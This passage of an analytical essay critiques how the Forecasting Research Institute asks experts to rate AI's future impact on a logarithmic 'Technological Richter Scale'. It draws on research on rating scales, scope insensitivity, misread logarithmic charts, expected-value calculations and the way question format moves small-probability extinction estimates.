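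Silver puts electricity on the same level as they do, next to the car and the internet, but he describes inventions of that size as "truly seismic" and disruptive throughout society. Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, treats the same level as a disappointment. He calls the scenario where AI progress fizzles out "only internet big", and thinks AI would reach at least 8.0 even then. At level 8, he gives at least a 70% chance of a very good outcome. At 9 or more, he thinks people should be very worried, and he would consider trying to postpone a 10 until they are ready.

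Other critics accept much of what Narayanan expects but object to the word "normal". The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* responds to an interview in which Narayanan described a future where company heads could hand most of their big decisions to AI. The writer thinks this is nothing like the internet, and that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison because it replaced muscle and left thinking to people. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but thinks AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. The forum version of her post draws the opposite policy conclusion from Narayanan and Kapoor's, that better governance and technical progress on alignment are extremely urgent.

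Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP paper with Murphy and colleagues. If he and Silver both gave AI an 8, FRI would record agreement, even though one of them might have in mind a gradual change that institutions can absorb with some effort, and the other a sudden upheaval. A single rating doesn't show how fast the change would happen, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

### Rating electricity as well

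FRI could borrow the vignette method by having each panelist rate some past technologies on the same scale as AI. It could also ask them to rate a hypothetical AI whose effects the survey describes. The description might read, "By 2040, AI does half of all office work in rich countries, average incomes there have doubled since 2025, and little has changed in poor countries." The table shows invented answers from two panelists, using single ratings with decimals for simplicity.

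| | Panelist A | Panelist B |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| The printing press | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Electricity | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| The hypothetical AI | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| AI by 2040 | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Panelist A rates AI slightly higher than panelist B does, but A places it just above the internet and below the printing press, whereas B places it above electricity. AI can take nine positions relative to the four anchors, from 1 (below the internet) through 2 (equal to it) to 9 (above the hypothetical AI). A places AI in position 3 and B in position 7.

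A formula that King and colleagues use to explain their method gives a finer answer. Applied here, it places AI on a scale where the internet is 0 and electricity is 1. AI's position is (8.2 − 8.0) / (9.0 − 8.0) = 0.2 for A and (8.0 − 6.5) / (7.8 − 6.5) = 1.15 for B. B therefore expects much more from AI than A does, even though A's raw rating for AI was higher.

The correction's weakness is that it treats every difference in panelists' ratings of the anchors as a difference in how they use the scale. Panelists may also disagree about how much the printing press mattered. Someone who thinks technology drives history would rate everything in the table highly, including AI, and the correction would remove the effect of that belief along with any habit of giving high numbers. Bartoshuk had a similar problem with salt, a standard that varied with what she was measuring and so hid part of the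 real difference.

Precise wording would help, such as "electricity's total effect on the world up to the year 2000". Using the hypothetical AI helps more, because every panelist is told the same facts about it. Its description should list outcomes rather than abilities, because panelists disagree about what a given level of AI ability would lead to. They might still fill in the gaps differently, with enthusiasts imagining better hospitals and worriers imagining mass surveillance.

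Nuclear weapons would be a useful fifth anchor, because a panelist who subtracts harms from benefits would be unlikely to give them the 9 that Silver gave them. FRI should probably ask about AI first and then present the anchors in random order, as King and colleagues recommend. It should also allow decimals, because panelists restricted to six whole levels would give many of the anchors the same rating. To save time, FRI could ask a random subset of the panel the extra questions and use a statistical model to estimate how different kinds of people use the scale.

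### Comparing technologies in pairs

Panelists could also say which of two technologies had the greater impact, without needing to know what a 7 means. Mowshowitz did this informally with polls of his readers. Electricity easily beat the internet, cars and air conditioning. The microwave oven, a 6 on Silver's scale, lost badly to technologies in the 7s. His voters chose to take part and may share his outlook.

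The psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in 1927 how to turn such votes into a scale. He assumed that a person's impression of an item's size varies a little from one judgment to the next, following a bell curve. The order of two items will then change often if they are similar in size and rarely if they are far apart, so we can estimate the distance between them from the share of votes each receives. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler version, in which each item has a strength and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths.

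If 80% of voters choose electricity over the internet, electricity's strength is four times the internet's, because 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If 75% choose the internet over the microwave oven, the internet is three times as strong as the microwave. Electricity should then be 12 times as strong as the microwave and win 12 / 13 of the votes, or about 92%. If an actual vote between the two came out far from 92%, that would suggest voters are not judging by one common standard, perhaps because they think of convenience in one pair and historical importance in another.

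FRI could ask each panelist for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 will be greater than electricity's was by 2000, and repeat the question for the internet and the printing press. Panelists' different ways of using a numbered scale couldn't affect their answers, though FRI would still need to tell them whether harms count. But votes measure agreement more than the size of the difference in impact. If every voter thought electricity had mattered slightly more than the internet, electricity would win 100% of the votes, and the Bradley–Terry model would estimate it to be infinitely stronger. Paired comparisons can therefore rank technologies, but they can't show whether AI would matter twice as much as electricity or ten times as much.

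## Can people judge sizes on a logarithmic scale?

Silver's scale has tenfold steps, so a panelist has to judge how many times more one technology mattered than another. Psychologists have tested for decades how well people make such judgments, but mostly with lights, sounds or sums of money. Few of the participants were experts in anything relevant, so only some of the findings are likely to apply to a panel of AI specialists.

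### Twice as bright, ten times as bright

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens developed magnitude estimation in the mid-20th century. In this method, an experimenter shows someone a grey patch and tells her that its brightness is 10. If the next patch looks twice as bright, she answers 20, and if it looks half as bright, she answers 5. Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, summed up the results in the rule that equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. This is a power law, in which perceived intensity is k × I^a, where I is the physical intensity, k depends on the units, and the exponent a depends on the kind of sensation.

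The exponent for brightness is about 0.33, according to Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents*. Doubling the light makes a patch look only 1.26 times as bright (2^0.33), and making it look ten times as bright takes about a thousand times as much light. For electric current applied to the fingers, the exponent is about 3.5, so doubling the current makes it feel about 11 times as strong. The power law also fits some social judgments, such as how severe a crime is, according to *Stimulation Induced Changes in Ratio Scaling Between and Within Hemispheres*. It could therefore also hold for judgments of how important technologies are, but nobody knows whether the exponent would be nearer to 0.3 or 3.

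Stevens also asked people to rate stimuli on a fixed set of categories, such as 1 to 7, and to space the categories evenly. On all nine kinds of stimulus he examined, these ratings rose more and more slowly as the magnitude estimates went up. In *On scales of sensation*, Marks (1974) collected dozens of loudness experiments and found a median exponent of 0.54 when people judged ratios, but 0.27 when they rated categories or the distances between sounds. If the sound pressure rises a hundredfold, the first exponent implies a 12-fold rise in loudness and the second a 3.5-fold rise. Exponents also varied two- or threefold between experiments that used the same kind of method.

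Marks thought that both methods were valid but that one measured size and the other similarity. A listener judging size may give three sounds loudnesses of 1, 2 and 3. When judging similarity, the same listener may say that the second sounds more like the third than like the first.

FRI's question looks like a category scale because it has six named steps in a row, but the tenfold steps require raters to judge ratios. To illustrate how much this could matter, the table shows the sound pressure that would produce each of six evenly spaced loudness ratings, calculated from a curve with Marks's category exponent of 0.27.

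| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pressure (lowest = 1) | 1 | 13 | 58 | 170 | 388 | 763 |
| Multiple of the previous one | | 13 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

If experts rated technologies the way listeners rate loudness, impact would increase 13-fold from level 5 to level 6 but only double from level 9 to level 10. The exact figures depend on where the ratings start, but the steps would shrink wherever that is. The 1.6-fold and 2.5-fold increases calculated earlier from FRI's averages are based on the assumption that panelists treat every step as a tenfold increase, as it is in Silver's book.

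People may also find ratios themselves hard to judge. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, point out that if the reference patch is 10, patches five and ten times darker should get 2 and 1, a gap of 1, while patches five and ten times brighter should get 50 and 100, a gap of 50. They suspected that many people hesitate to use such large numbers for the bright patches. In one experiment, 34 participants first said whether a patch was brighter or darker than the reference, then gave a number above 10 for how much brighter or darker it was. The relation between light and perceived brightness was close to a straight line, without Stevens's usual curve. Another group of 36 gave similar results for shades of red.

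These were small experiments, mostly with people who had the patches in front of them. LEAP's panelists are probably better at arithmetic than those people, but they have to compare an imagined 2040 with events that nobody alive remembers, which seems harder than comparing two grey patches.

### Millions, billions and unfamiliar endpoints

David Landy, a psychologist, asked people to mark numbers on a line that ran from one thousand to one billion. One million belongs almost at the left end, about a thousandth of the way along. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* reports that about half the participants did well, but about 35% put one million near the middle and spaced the other numbers evenly on either side, as if "thousand, million, billion" were equal steps. These people also tended to be more optimistic about imaginary political strategies that would achieve very little.

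The shortcut does no harm when a panelist chooses a level, since Silver's levels are supposed to be evenly spaced, but it can mislead her or a reader of the results about how much the levels differ in impact. If credit cards, at level 7, have an impact of 1, electricity, at level 8, has an impact of 10, and the Industrial Revolution, at level 9, has an impact of 100. An invention with an impact midway between those of credit cards and the Industrial Revolution, about 50, belongs at 8.7, well above electricity.

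People struggle with large numbers in some experiments, but in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, participants placed numbers of up to 100 million about as accurately as much smaller ones. They may have done this by mentally crossing out the zeros. Panelists who compare AI with the wheel or the rise of humans can't do the same, because those impacts don't come as written numbers.

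An unfamiliar endpoint can distort answers even when people are good with numbers. In *Straightening Up*, Matthews and Chesney (2011) gave university students a number line that ended at 0.999 × 10^4.5, which is about 31,600. Most people in pilot tests had thought this endpoint was roughly 10,000. The students spread the numbers below 10,000 across nearly three times as much of the line as they should have and crowded the larger numbers into the rest. After they saw a single slide with 16,000 marked about halfway along the line, their placements were almost perfectly proportional.

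This finding probably applies to experts too, because it depends on an unfamiliar endpoint and not on poor numeracy. The same students placed numbers accurately when the whole task used ordinary notation. Few panelists have a sense of how much bigger the rise of humans was than electricity, so FRI could give them a calibrating example, such as "a technology with 30 times the impact of electricity would be midway between levels 9 and 10". Practice could also help. *Dealing with Big Numbers* found that an exercise in aligning very long times and distances with familiar ones improved people's estimates, and that what they learned about one carried over to the other.

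### When size hardly matters

In some surveys, people seem to ignore size almost completely. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon expected the authorities to base part of their damages claim on a survey of what the public would pay to prevent such harm, so it hired researchers to test whether that kind of survey works. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88, according to the essay *Scope Insensitivity*. A hundred times as many birds raised the payment by a tenth, which gives an exponent of about 0.02 when a power law is fitted to the smallest and largest groups.

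Exxon stood to gain from a poor result, although Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that the company had no influence on what they studied or how. Other researchers have since run many more tests. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to critics who thought such tests were rare, counts more than 30 that used separate groups. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people about preventing oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, but their main analysis was ambiguous. *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people would pay more to protect 50% of the Amazon rainforest than 20% after seeing it in virtual reality. A high-quality video worked just as well. People may respond to size better when they can picture it.

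A related finding about human lives has held up less well. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) reported that people valued saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives were at risk. FORRT's database of replications records three attempts to repeat the paper's first experiment, all of which found the opposite effect.

The bird result is a poor guide to LEAP. Each group in the bird study saw only one number, whereas LEAP panelists see all six levels side by side and don't have to pay for a higher rating. They are therefore unlikely to treat credit cards and the Industrial Revolution as equivalent, but they might make a subtler version of the same mistake. *Scope Insensitivity* suggests that people picture a single exhausted bird and put a price on that image. An expert who thinks of AI as, say, a brilliant doctor on every phone might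 likewise rate that image, with little thought for how many people would have such a phone by 2040.

Irrelevant numbers can also pull people's estimates towards them, an effect known as anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Anchoring also affects sums of money. Desvousges and colleagues mention an earlier survey about water quality in the Monongahela River, in which interviewers who started the bidding at $125 seemed to get higher answers than those who used some other formats. A starting price is less arbitrary than a number from a wheel, since people might reasonably take it as a hint about the real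 cost.

FRI doesn't suggest an answer in the impact question. But before panelists answered again in 2026, it had published its 2025 headline result, that the median expert expected a "technology of the century". Some of the experts who made level 8 their first choice in 2026 may have followed that published answer, which would make the two rounds less independent than they appear.

### Scientists and logarithmic charts

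Even trained scientists often misread graphs with logarithmic axes. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 623 members of the Ecological Society of America, who were randomly shown the same relationships on either ordinary or logarithmic axes. Overall, 93% interpreted the ordinary graphs correctly, and 56% the logarithmic ones. On one item, the figures were 86% and 9%.

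One question was about how steeply two animal populations changed with distance. On ordinary axes, most respondents saw that one changed faster at short distances and the other at long distances, but on logarithmic axes most wrongly thought that the same population always changed faster. Menge adds in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* that respondents' understanding was not related to their age, career stage or confidence with logarithms. A referee who helped to get an early version of the paper rejected had misread its axes, thinking that a range of 1 to 100 metres went up to 10^100 metres.

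In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans the country's COVID-19 death toll on either an ordinary or a logarithmic chart and asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). Of those who saw the ordinary chart, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one (Mother Jones, *Chart Trivia*, 2020). People who saw the logarithmic chart also predicted an average of 71,250 deaths a week later, while the true figure was 54,256.

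Logarithmic charts can also help people predict growth. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested 95 students in Lithuania on invented case counts for three countries. When asked to read a value off the chart, 86% of students were right with the ordinary axis and 42% with the logarithmic one. But when asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic axis and only 60% with the ordinary one. Computer science students did no better than language students at first, though they learned more from a short lesson. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also found that logarithmic charts helped people foresee growth.

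In Lithuania, the most common error was misreading a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis. The point's value was about 300, but many students answered 500. The same error could affect impact ratings, because a rating of 8.5 on Silver's scale means about three times the impact of level 8, not five times. FRI's panelists don't read charts to answer the question, so the percentages above can't be applied to them. But the ecologists' results make it hard to assume that experts think correctly in tenfold steps just because they have used logarithms for years.

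### Ten times or thirty-two times

Silver's earthquake analogy adds some confusion, because each step in magnitude multiplies the height of the waves by ten but the energy released by about 32, as North Coast Journal's *Orders of Magnitude* explains. Charles Richter defined his scale by the wave height that instruments record. In the passage that *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes, however, Silver writes that Richter created it to quantify the energy released and that a magnitude 7 is "ten times more powerful" than a 6.

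People often treat each step in earthquake magnitude as a tenfold increase in energy, when it is about a 32-fold increase. MathBench's *Measuring the power of an earthquake*, a lesson for biology students at the University of Maryland, makes this mistake. In National Geographic, Bullard (2015), in *What Earthquake Maps Should Really Look Like*, correctly writes that a magnitude 8 earthquake releases a million times more energy than a magnitude 4, but then explains that each number represents a factor of ten. Four steps of ten would give only 10,000 times more energy, so reaching a million takes steps of about 32.

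Electricity is two levels below the rise of humans, so a panelist who remembers the factor of 32 for energy would put the rise of humans at about a thousand times the impact of electricity, instead of a hundred times. The factor matters as much to anyone who converts the ratings into multiples. The experts' rise of 0.20 levels between 2025 and 2026 multiplies expected impact by 2 if each step means 32, but by 1.6 if each step means 10. The superforecasters' rise of 0.39 levels multiplies it by nearly 4 instead of 2.5. FRI could remove the ambiguity by stating which factor it means.

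### Big or merely rare

Silver's scale also defines each level by both size and rarity. The two definitions match only if inventions of a given size keep appearing at the same rate.

Even the standard examples don't fit the scale very well. Carl Benz patented his car in 1886, four years after Edison's first power station opened, so FRI's two examples of a technology of the century arrived almost together. At level 9, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons all arrived within about 500 years, though each is supposed to be the technology of a millennium. Silver allows for this by calling a level 8 invention "a candidate for technology of the century", but FRI's label leaves out "candidate".

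The mismatch could become much larger if AI speeds up invention. Suppose a panelist expects AI to have had the same impact as electricity by 2040, and expects nine other inventions of that size to appear in the same century. AI is then an 8 by size but a 7 by rarity, because it is one of ten such inventions in a hundred years, or about one a decade. She might also credit AI with two of the other nine, if both arrive before 2040, which would make its total impact three times electricity's, or about 8.5. She could therefore give the same forecast a 7, an 8 or an 8.5, a range more than seven times as wide as the experts' average rise between the two rounds.

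If inventions of every size arrive N times as often as they used to, rating an invention by its rarity instead of its size lowers the rating by the base-10 logarithm of N, which is about half a level for a threefold speed-up and a full level for a tenfold one. Rating by rarity also requires panelists to guess what people will invent after 2040, when 60 years of the century will remain. The two ratings differ most for panelists who expect AI to speed up research, and those panelists are probably among the ones who expect AI to have the largest impact. If they rate by rarity, their ratings will understate the change they expect. FRI could avoid this by describing each level only by its size, without mentioning decades, centuries or millennia.

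## What is lost at the top of the scale and in the average?

FRI's scale stops at 10, whatever factor separates its levels. A panelist who expects something far bigger than the rise of humans has to rate it 10, the same as someone who expects an event that only just qualifies for a 10.

Statisticians call such data top-coded. For example, a statistical agency may protect the privacy of very rich households by recording every income above some limit as the limit itself. If five households earn $30,000, $50,000, $70,000, $90,000 and $2 million, their average income is $448,000. If the agency records every income above $100,000 as $100,000, the average falls to $68,000. The median, the income of the middle household, is $70,000 either way.

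### Crowding at the top, and avoiding it

A ceiling effect occurs when so many answers fall at the highest option that researchers can no longer tell those respondents apart or detect a rise in their ratings. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* describes this effect in a questionnaire about patients' satisfaction with drugs that prevent blood clots. Researchers in this field usually accept up to 15% of respondents at the maximum, and 10.3% of the patients had the maximum overall score. But 43.1% scored so close to the maximum that the questionnaire could not have detected an improvement in their satisfaction.

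Adding options to a scale helps a little. *End-of-life practices in Danish ICUs* describes a questionnaire on end-of-life care whose developers lengthened its scales from four or five options to six. The share of questions on which more than half the answers fell in the top option dropped from 25% to 10%. In the main survey, 45% of the questions still had more than 15% of their answers in the top option.

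Ceiling effects do the most harm when ratings are used to set priorities. In *Stakeholder Priorities for Strengthening Sports Medicine Services in Kazakhstan*, 100 people rated the importance of 12 areas on a five-point scale. Just over 53% of the ratings were 5s, and a quarter of the respondents gave all 12 areas a 5. Whether those respondents meant it or just ticked the same box each time, their answers can't help a health ministry choose between the areas.

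Many people do the opposite and avoid the ends of a scale. *Zero party data between hype and hope*, a paper on the accuracy of data that customers volunteer, gives the example of people who tick "agree" rather than "strongly agree". Health researchers meet the same reluctance when they ask people to mark on a line how good or bad a state of health is. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* explains that researchers can compare different people's marks if the line runs from death to perfect health, but that vague ends such as "worst imaginable" and "best imaginable" make comparison difficult. FRI's top label, "epoch-defining event", is closer to the vague kind.

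Both habits could affect the impact ratings. A panelist who dislikes extremes might put 5% on level 10 when she believes 10%. Crowding seems less serious, since the experts gave level 10 an average probability of only 11% in 2026. The 15% rule doesn't apply directly, because it counts respondents at the maximum, while FRI's figure is an average of probabilities. But the ceiling biases FRI's count of the panelists whose ratings rose or fell by more than one level between the two rounds. Anyone whose expected level was already 9 or higher in 2025 could not have risen by more than one level but could have fallen by several.

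### Everything that counts as a 10

The more serious loss at the top is that level 10 combines futures with almost nothing in common. People might flourish after AI ends most disease and poverty. AI might take control from humans, which is Silver's leading example. Or everybody might die. FRI's wording, an event "that alters the fate of the planet", fits all three.

Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* shows how a single rating can cover very different outcomes. Its author uses "Richter 10.0 AI" to mean AI that can do nearly anything people can, combined with robots that can do nearly all physical work and big advances in materials and manufacturing. He thinks the result might go "very very well, or very very badly". He mentions a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas chart that includes paths for economic output under both a "benign singularity" and human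 extinction. Both would be a 10, although output soars on the first path and collapses on the second.

The futures that count as a 10 also differ enormously in size. In one of the author's scenarios, robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and build copies of themselves, and 20 years later ten trillion digital minds there are doing about a million times as much research as humanity does. If, by 2040, AI had remade the economy ten times more thoroughly than the Industrial Revolution did but everyone still lived on Earth, that would also be a 10. Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, suggests one could argue for an 11, since Silver defines a 10 by its effect on the planet and machines smarter than people could change the destiny of the universe.

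Silver's book includes a chart of how good or bad the outcome would probably be at each level AI might reach, and the balance varies by level. At level 10, he gives even odds of a very good or very bad outcome. Mowshowitz finds the chart too pessimistic about the lower levels. If AI stopped in the 7s, he would be at least 90% confident of a substantially good outcome. He thinks the chart is reasonable for level 9 but too optimistic for level 10, where he expects control to pass to the smarter machines as people compete by handing them more and more decisions.

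Mowshowitz also finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 without reaching level 10 soon afterwards. FRI's experts gave level 9 more than twice the probability of level 10. The two views can be consistent, because AI could be at level 9 at the question's 2040 deadline and reach level 10 a few years later. Anyone who agrees with Mowshowitz would therefore read part of the 24% on level 9 as a forecast that AI will reach level 10 soon after 2040.

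### Average level and expected impact

Suppose that a level 8 technology has an impact of one unit. With tenfold steps, level 9 is worth 10 units and level 10 is worth 100. In the 2026 figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 and the other 30% to lower levels. The expected impact is each level's impact multiplied by its probability, added up:

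0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 13.75 units

The lower levels add at most 0.03 units, so the total is about 13.8 units, which corresponds to level 9.1. Level 10 accounts for 11 of those units, or about 80%.

FRI reported an average level of 8.06, which corresponds to only 1.15 units, a twelfth of the expected impact. That average comes from the experts who answered both rounds, but using the full panel wouldn't close the gap. Even if the remaining 30% were all on level 7, the panel's average would be 8.16.

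The two results differ because levels are logarithms. In an average of levels, a 10 counts as only two more than an 8, although its impact is 100 times as large. For example, one panelist might be certain of level 8, while another gives 50% to level 7, 20% to level 8, 10% to level 9 and 20% to level 10. Both have an average level of exactly 8, but the second panelist's expected impact is about 21 times as large as the first's.

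FRI doesn't state the factor between levels, so the table repeats the calculation with smaller and larger steps. It uses the experts' 2026 probabilities, with most of the lower 30% on level 7. The last column moves half of level 10's probability, 5.5 points, to an imaginary level 11.

| Impact of each level relative to the one below | Expected impact (level 8 = 1) | Equivalent level | Share supplied by level 10 | Expected impact with a level 11 |
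|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 8.7 | 46% | 3.1 |
| 10 times | 13.8 | 9.1 | 80% | 63 |
| 32 times | 121 | 9.4 | 93% | 1,870 |

The average level is 8.06 in every row. Adding level 11 moves 5.5% of the probability up one level, which raises the average by less than 0.06. The same change makes the expected impact more than four times as large if each level has ten times the impact of the one below, and about 15 times as large if each has 32 times the impact. The average level is therefore a poor guide to expected impact. Unless the steps between levels are much smaller than Silver intended, expected impact depends mostly on the category that FRI defined least well.

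The expected impact also depends on small probabilities that panelists may not have thought about for long. A panelist who is sure of level 8 but puts 2% on level 10 to be safe raises her expected impact from 1 unit to 2.98. Superforecasters gave level 10 a probability of 8.5%, and their expected impact with tenfold steps is about 11.2 units. The experts' figure is 13.8, and nearly all of the difference arises because they gave level 10 a probability 2.5 points higher.

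So far the calculation has counted good and bad effects alike. Suppose instead that harms count as negative, that every outcome below level 10 is good, and that a bad 10 is as bad as a good 10 is good. At Silver's even odds, the good and bad versions of level 10 cancel out, leaving about 2.8 units from the other levels. The total becomes negative if the chance of a good outcome at level 10 falls below about 37%, where level 10 contributes 0.11 × 100 × (0.37 − 0.63), or about −2.9 units. An optimist and a pessimist about level 10 could therefore accept the experts' whole distribution and still disagree about whether AI is worth having. People who think extinction is far worse than any good outcome is good would get a negative total even at much better odds of a good outcome.

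### In defence of the average

FRI could reasonably reply that it never meant the average to measure expected impact. An average or median level describes a fairly typical outcome, which is what many readers want to know. In the income example, the median household earned $70,000 however the agency treated the millionaire, and $448,000 would not describe a typical household's income. Someone planning a school curriculum for 2040 might sensibly prepare for a change like electricity, which is the middle of the experts' distribution, and leave the extreme cases to others.

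Expected impact can be made almost any size by adding extreme outcomes. Suppose a panelist puts 0.1% on a hypothetical level 13, for an AI that spreads through the galaxy. With tenfold steps, level 13 is worth 100,000 units, so that 0.1% adds 100 units, about seven times the total from everything the experts actually forecast. If she had put 0.01% there, it would have added 10. Hardly anyone can tell a 0.1% belief from a 0.01% belief by introspection, so this number is a weak basis for a decision. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) points out that experts often guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe because there is little empirical evidence. He accepts that such guesses may be the best evidence available, but he wants policymakers to use other tools for handling uncertainty too.

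These are good reasons not to replace 8.06 with 9.1 in a headline. But the average is still a poor guide to how much to spend on safety, because most of that spending, like fire insurance, is meant for atypical outcomes. The median is even less informative here. If all 24 percentage points on level 9 moved to level 10, the experts' median would still be level 8, and FRI could still run the headline "technology of the century" above a forecast with a 35% chance of a 10.

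### What to report instead

A summary of the ratings should start with the full distribution, giving a probability for each level from 5 to 10, so that readers can apply their own factor between levels or their own view of what a 10 is worth. The text of FRI's 2026 summary gives the experts' probabilities only for levels 8, 9 and 10. Leaving out the lower levels matters little for expected impact, but it matters to readers who want to know how likely the experts still think a disappointment is.

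If there is room for only one number, the share at level 9 or above is a better choice than the average level. For the experts in 2026 that share is 35%, whether each step on the scale means a factor of 3, 10 or 32 and whether or not the scale has a level 11. Level 9 or above also matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so readers can compare the share with his estimate of at least 10% within 20 years. The share still depends on how panelists understand level 9. It also treats a 9 and a 10 alike, so the 11% for level 10 should appear beside it.

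Both of these are averages over people, and an average of 11% can describe very different panels. Every expert might give level 10 about 11%, or one in ten might be certain of it while the others give it 1%. FRI could show which is closer to the truth by publishing the range of individual answers, as Murphy and colleagues did for other questions. For instance, they report that the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for more than half of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

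Good and bad outcomes need separate figures, which the Forecasting Research Institute's existing questions can't supply. Although 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, that share of people doesn't give a probability for any level of the scale. The institute's separate question about an AI-caused catastrophe covers extinction but leaves out a future in which AI takes control without killing large numbers of people.

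The simplest remedy is to ask panelists to split the probability they give each level between good and bad outcomes for people. Someone who gives level 10 an 11% probability might answer 6% good and 5% bad. At the top level, FRI could also ask how likely it is that humans are still in control, and how likely it is that they are extinct. Control needs a separate question because a panelist may think people could live well in a world run by machines, or badly in one run by other people.

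## How far does the form of the question move the answer?

More questions about level 10 would help, but people's answers about unlikely events can change enormously with the format of the question. FRI found this when it tested a second way of asking the public about extinction, and two other surveys about the future of AI had similar problems with dates and scenarios.

### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

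In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts spent about four months estimating threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. FRI also put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates recruited online. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures looked reasonable because they fell between the superforecasters' estimates (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

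FRI then asked the same people again, showing them about ten events of known probability, such as a tossed coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million). This time people gave their answers as a "1-in-X" chance. The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

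The estimated chance of extinction by 2100 had fallen from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. With a world population of 8 billion, the first estimate means 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. A government weighing AI safety against road safety would reach opposite conclusions from the two answers.

The same people gave both answers, so a difference between samples can't be the reason. But FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Percentages probably push answers up, because many people treat 1% as about the smallest chance there is. In 80,000 Hours' 2024 podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who works with FRI, gives the example of Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist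 asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%.

The list of examples probably pushes answers down. When FRI repeated the question without the rarest events on the list, several people chose the lowest remaining probability. Karger doesn't know whether they were badly calibrated or only wanted to convey that the risk was very low. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, an FRI post about plans for further research, describes another difficulty. People mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overrate its probability once asked to think about it.

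### Checking small probabilities against known ones

Reference events can also improve an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American's death would come from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. He said the correct figure was around 1 in 50,000, so her error shrank from a factor of at least 20 to about 1.4. This is one person answering one question, but it shows that reference events don't always pull people towards tiny numbers.

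Karger described a larger experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that uses questions with known answers to test which formats work best. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate small probabilities than others. He didn't yet know whether that would hold up, or whether reference events help on average. He also wanted to move in steps from familiar risks to unfamiliar ones, for example by asking about the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past lightning deaths are some guide to that, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction.

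Experts may be harder to sway than the public. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an FRI employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but that it probably mattered less for the tournament's participants. They explained that the experts had mostly thought about these risks before, and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, though FRI hadn't tried the 1-in-X version on either group when Karger gave his interview. Even a much smaller effect could still change the answer a lot. If the new format lowered the experts' 3% estimate of extinction caused by AI by a factor of only 100, it would become 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300.

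Most of LEAP's impact ratings are less exposed to this problem because panelists gave levels 8 and 9 probabilities of 35% and 24%, which are familiar from ordinary life. Level 10 is more vulnerable. A panelist who finds it far-fetched still has to enter a percentage, and she may enter 1 or 2 because nothing smaller comes to mind. If the experts believed level 10 had a 1.1% chance instead of 11%, and the other 9.9 percentage points belonged on level 8, the expected impact calculated earlier would fall from 13.8 units to about 4. FRI could test for this by asking a random half of the panel to give the chance of level 10 as 1 in X.

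### Every task or every job

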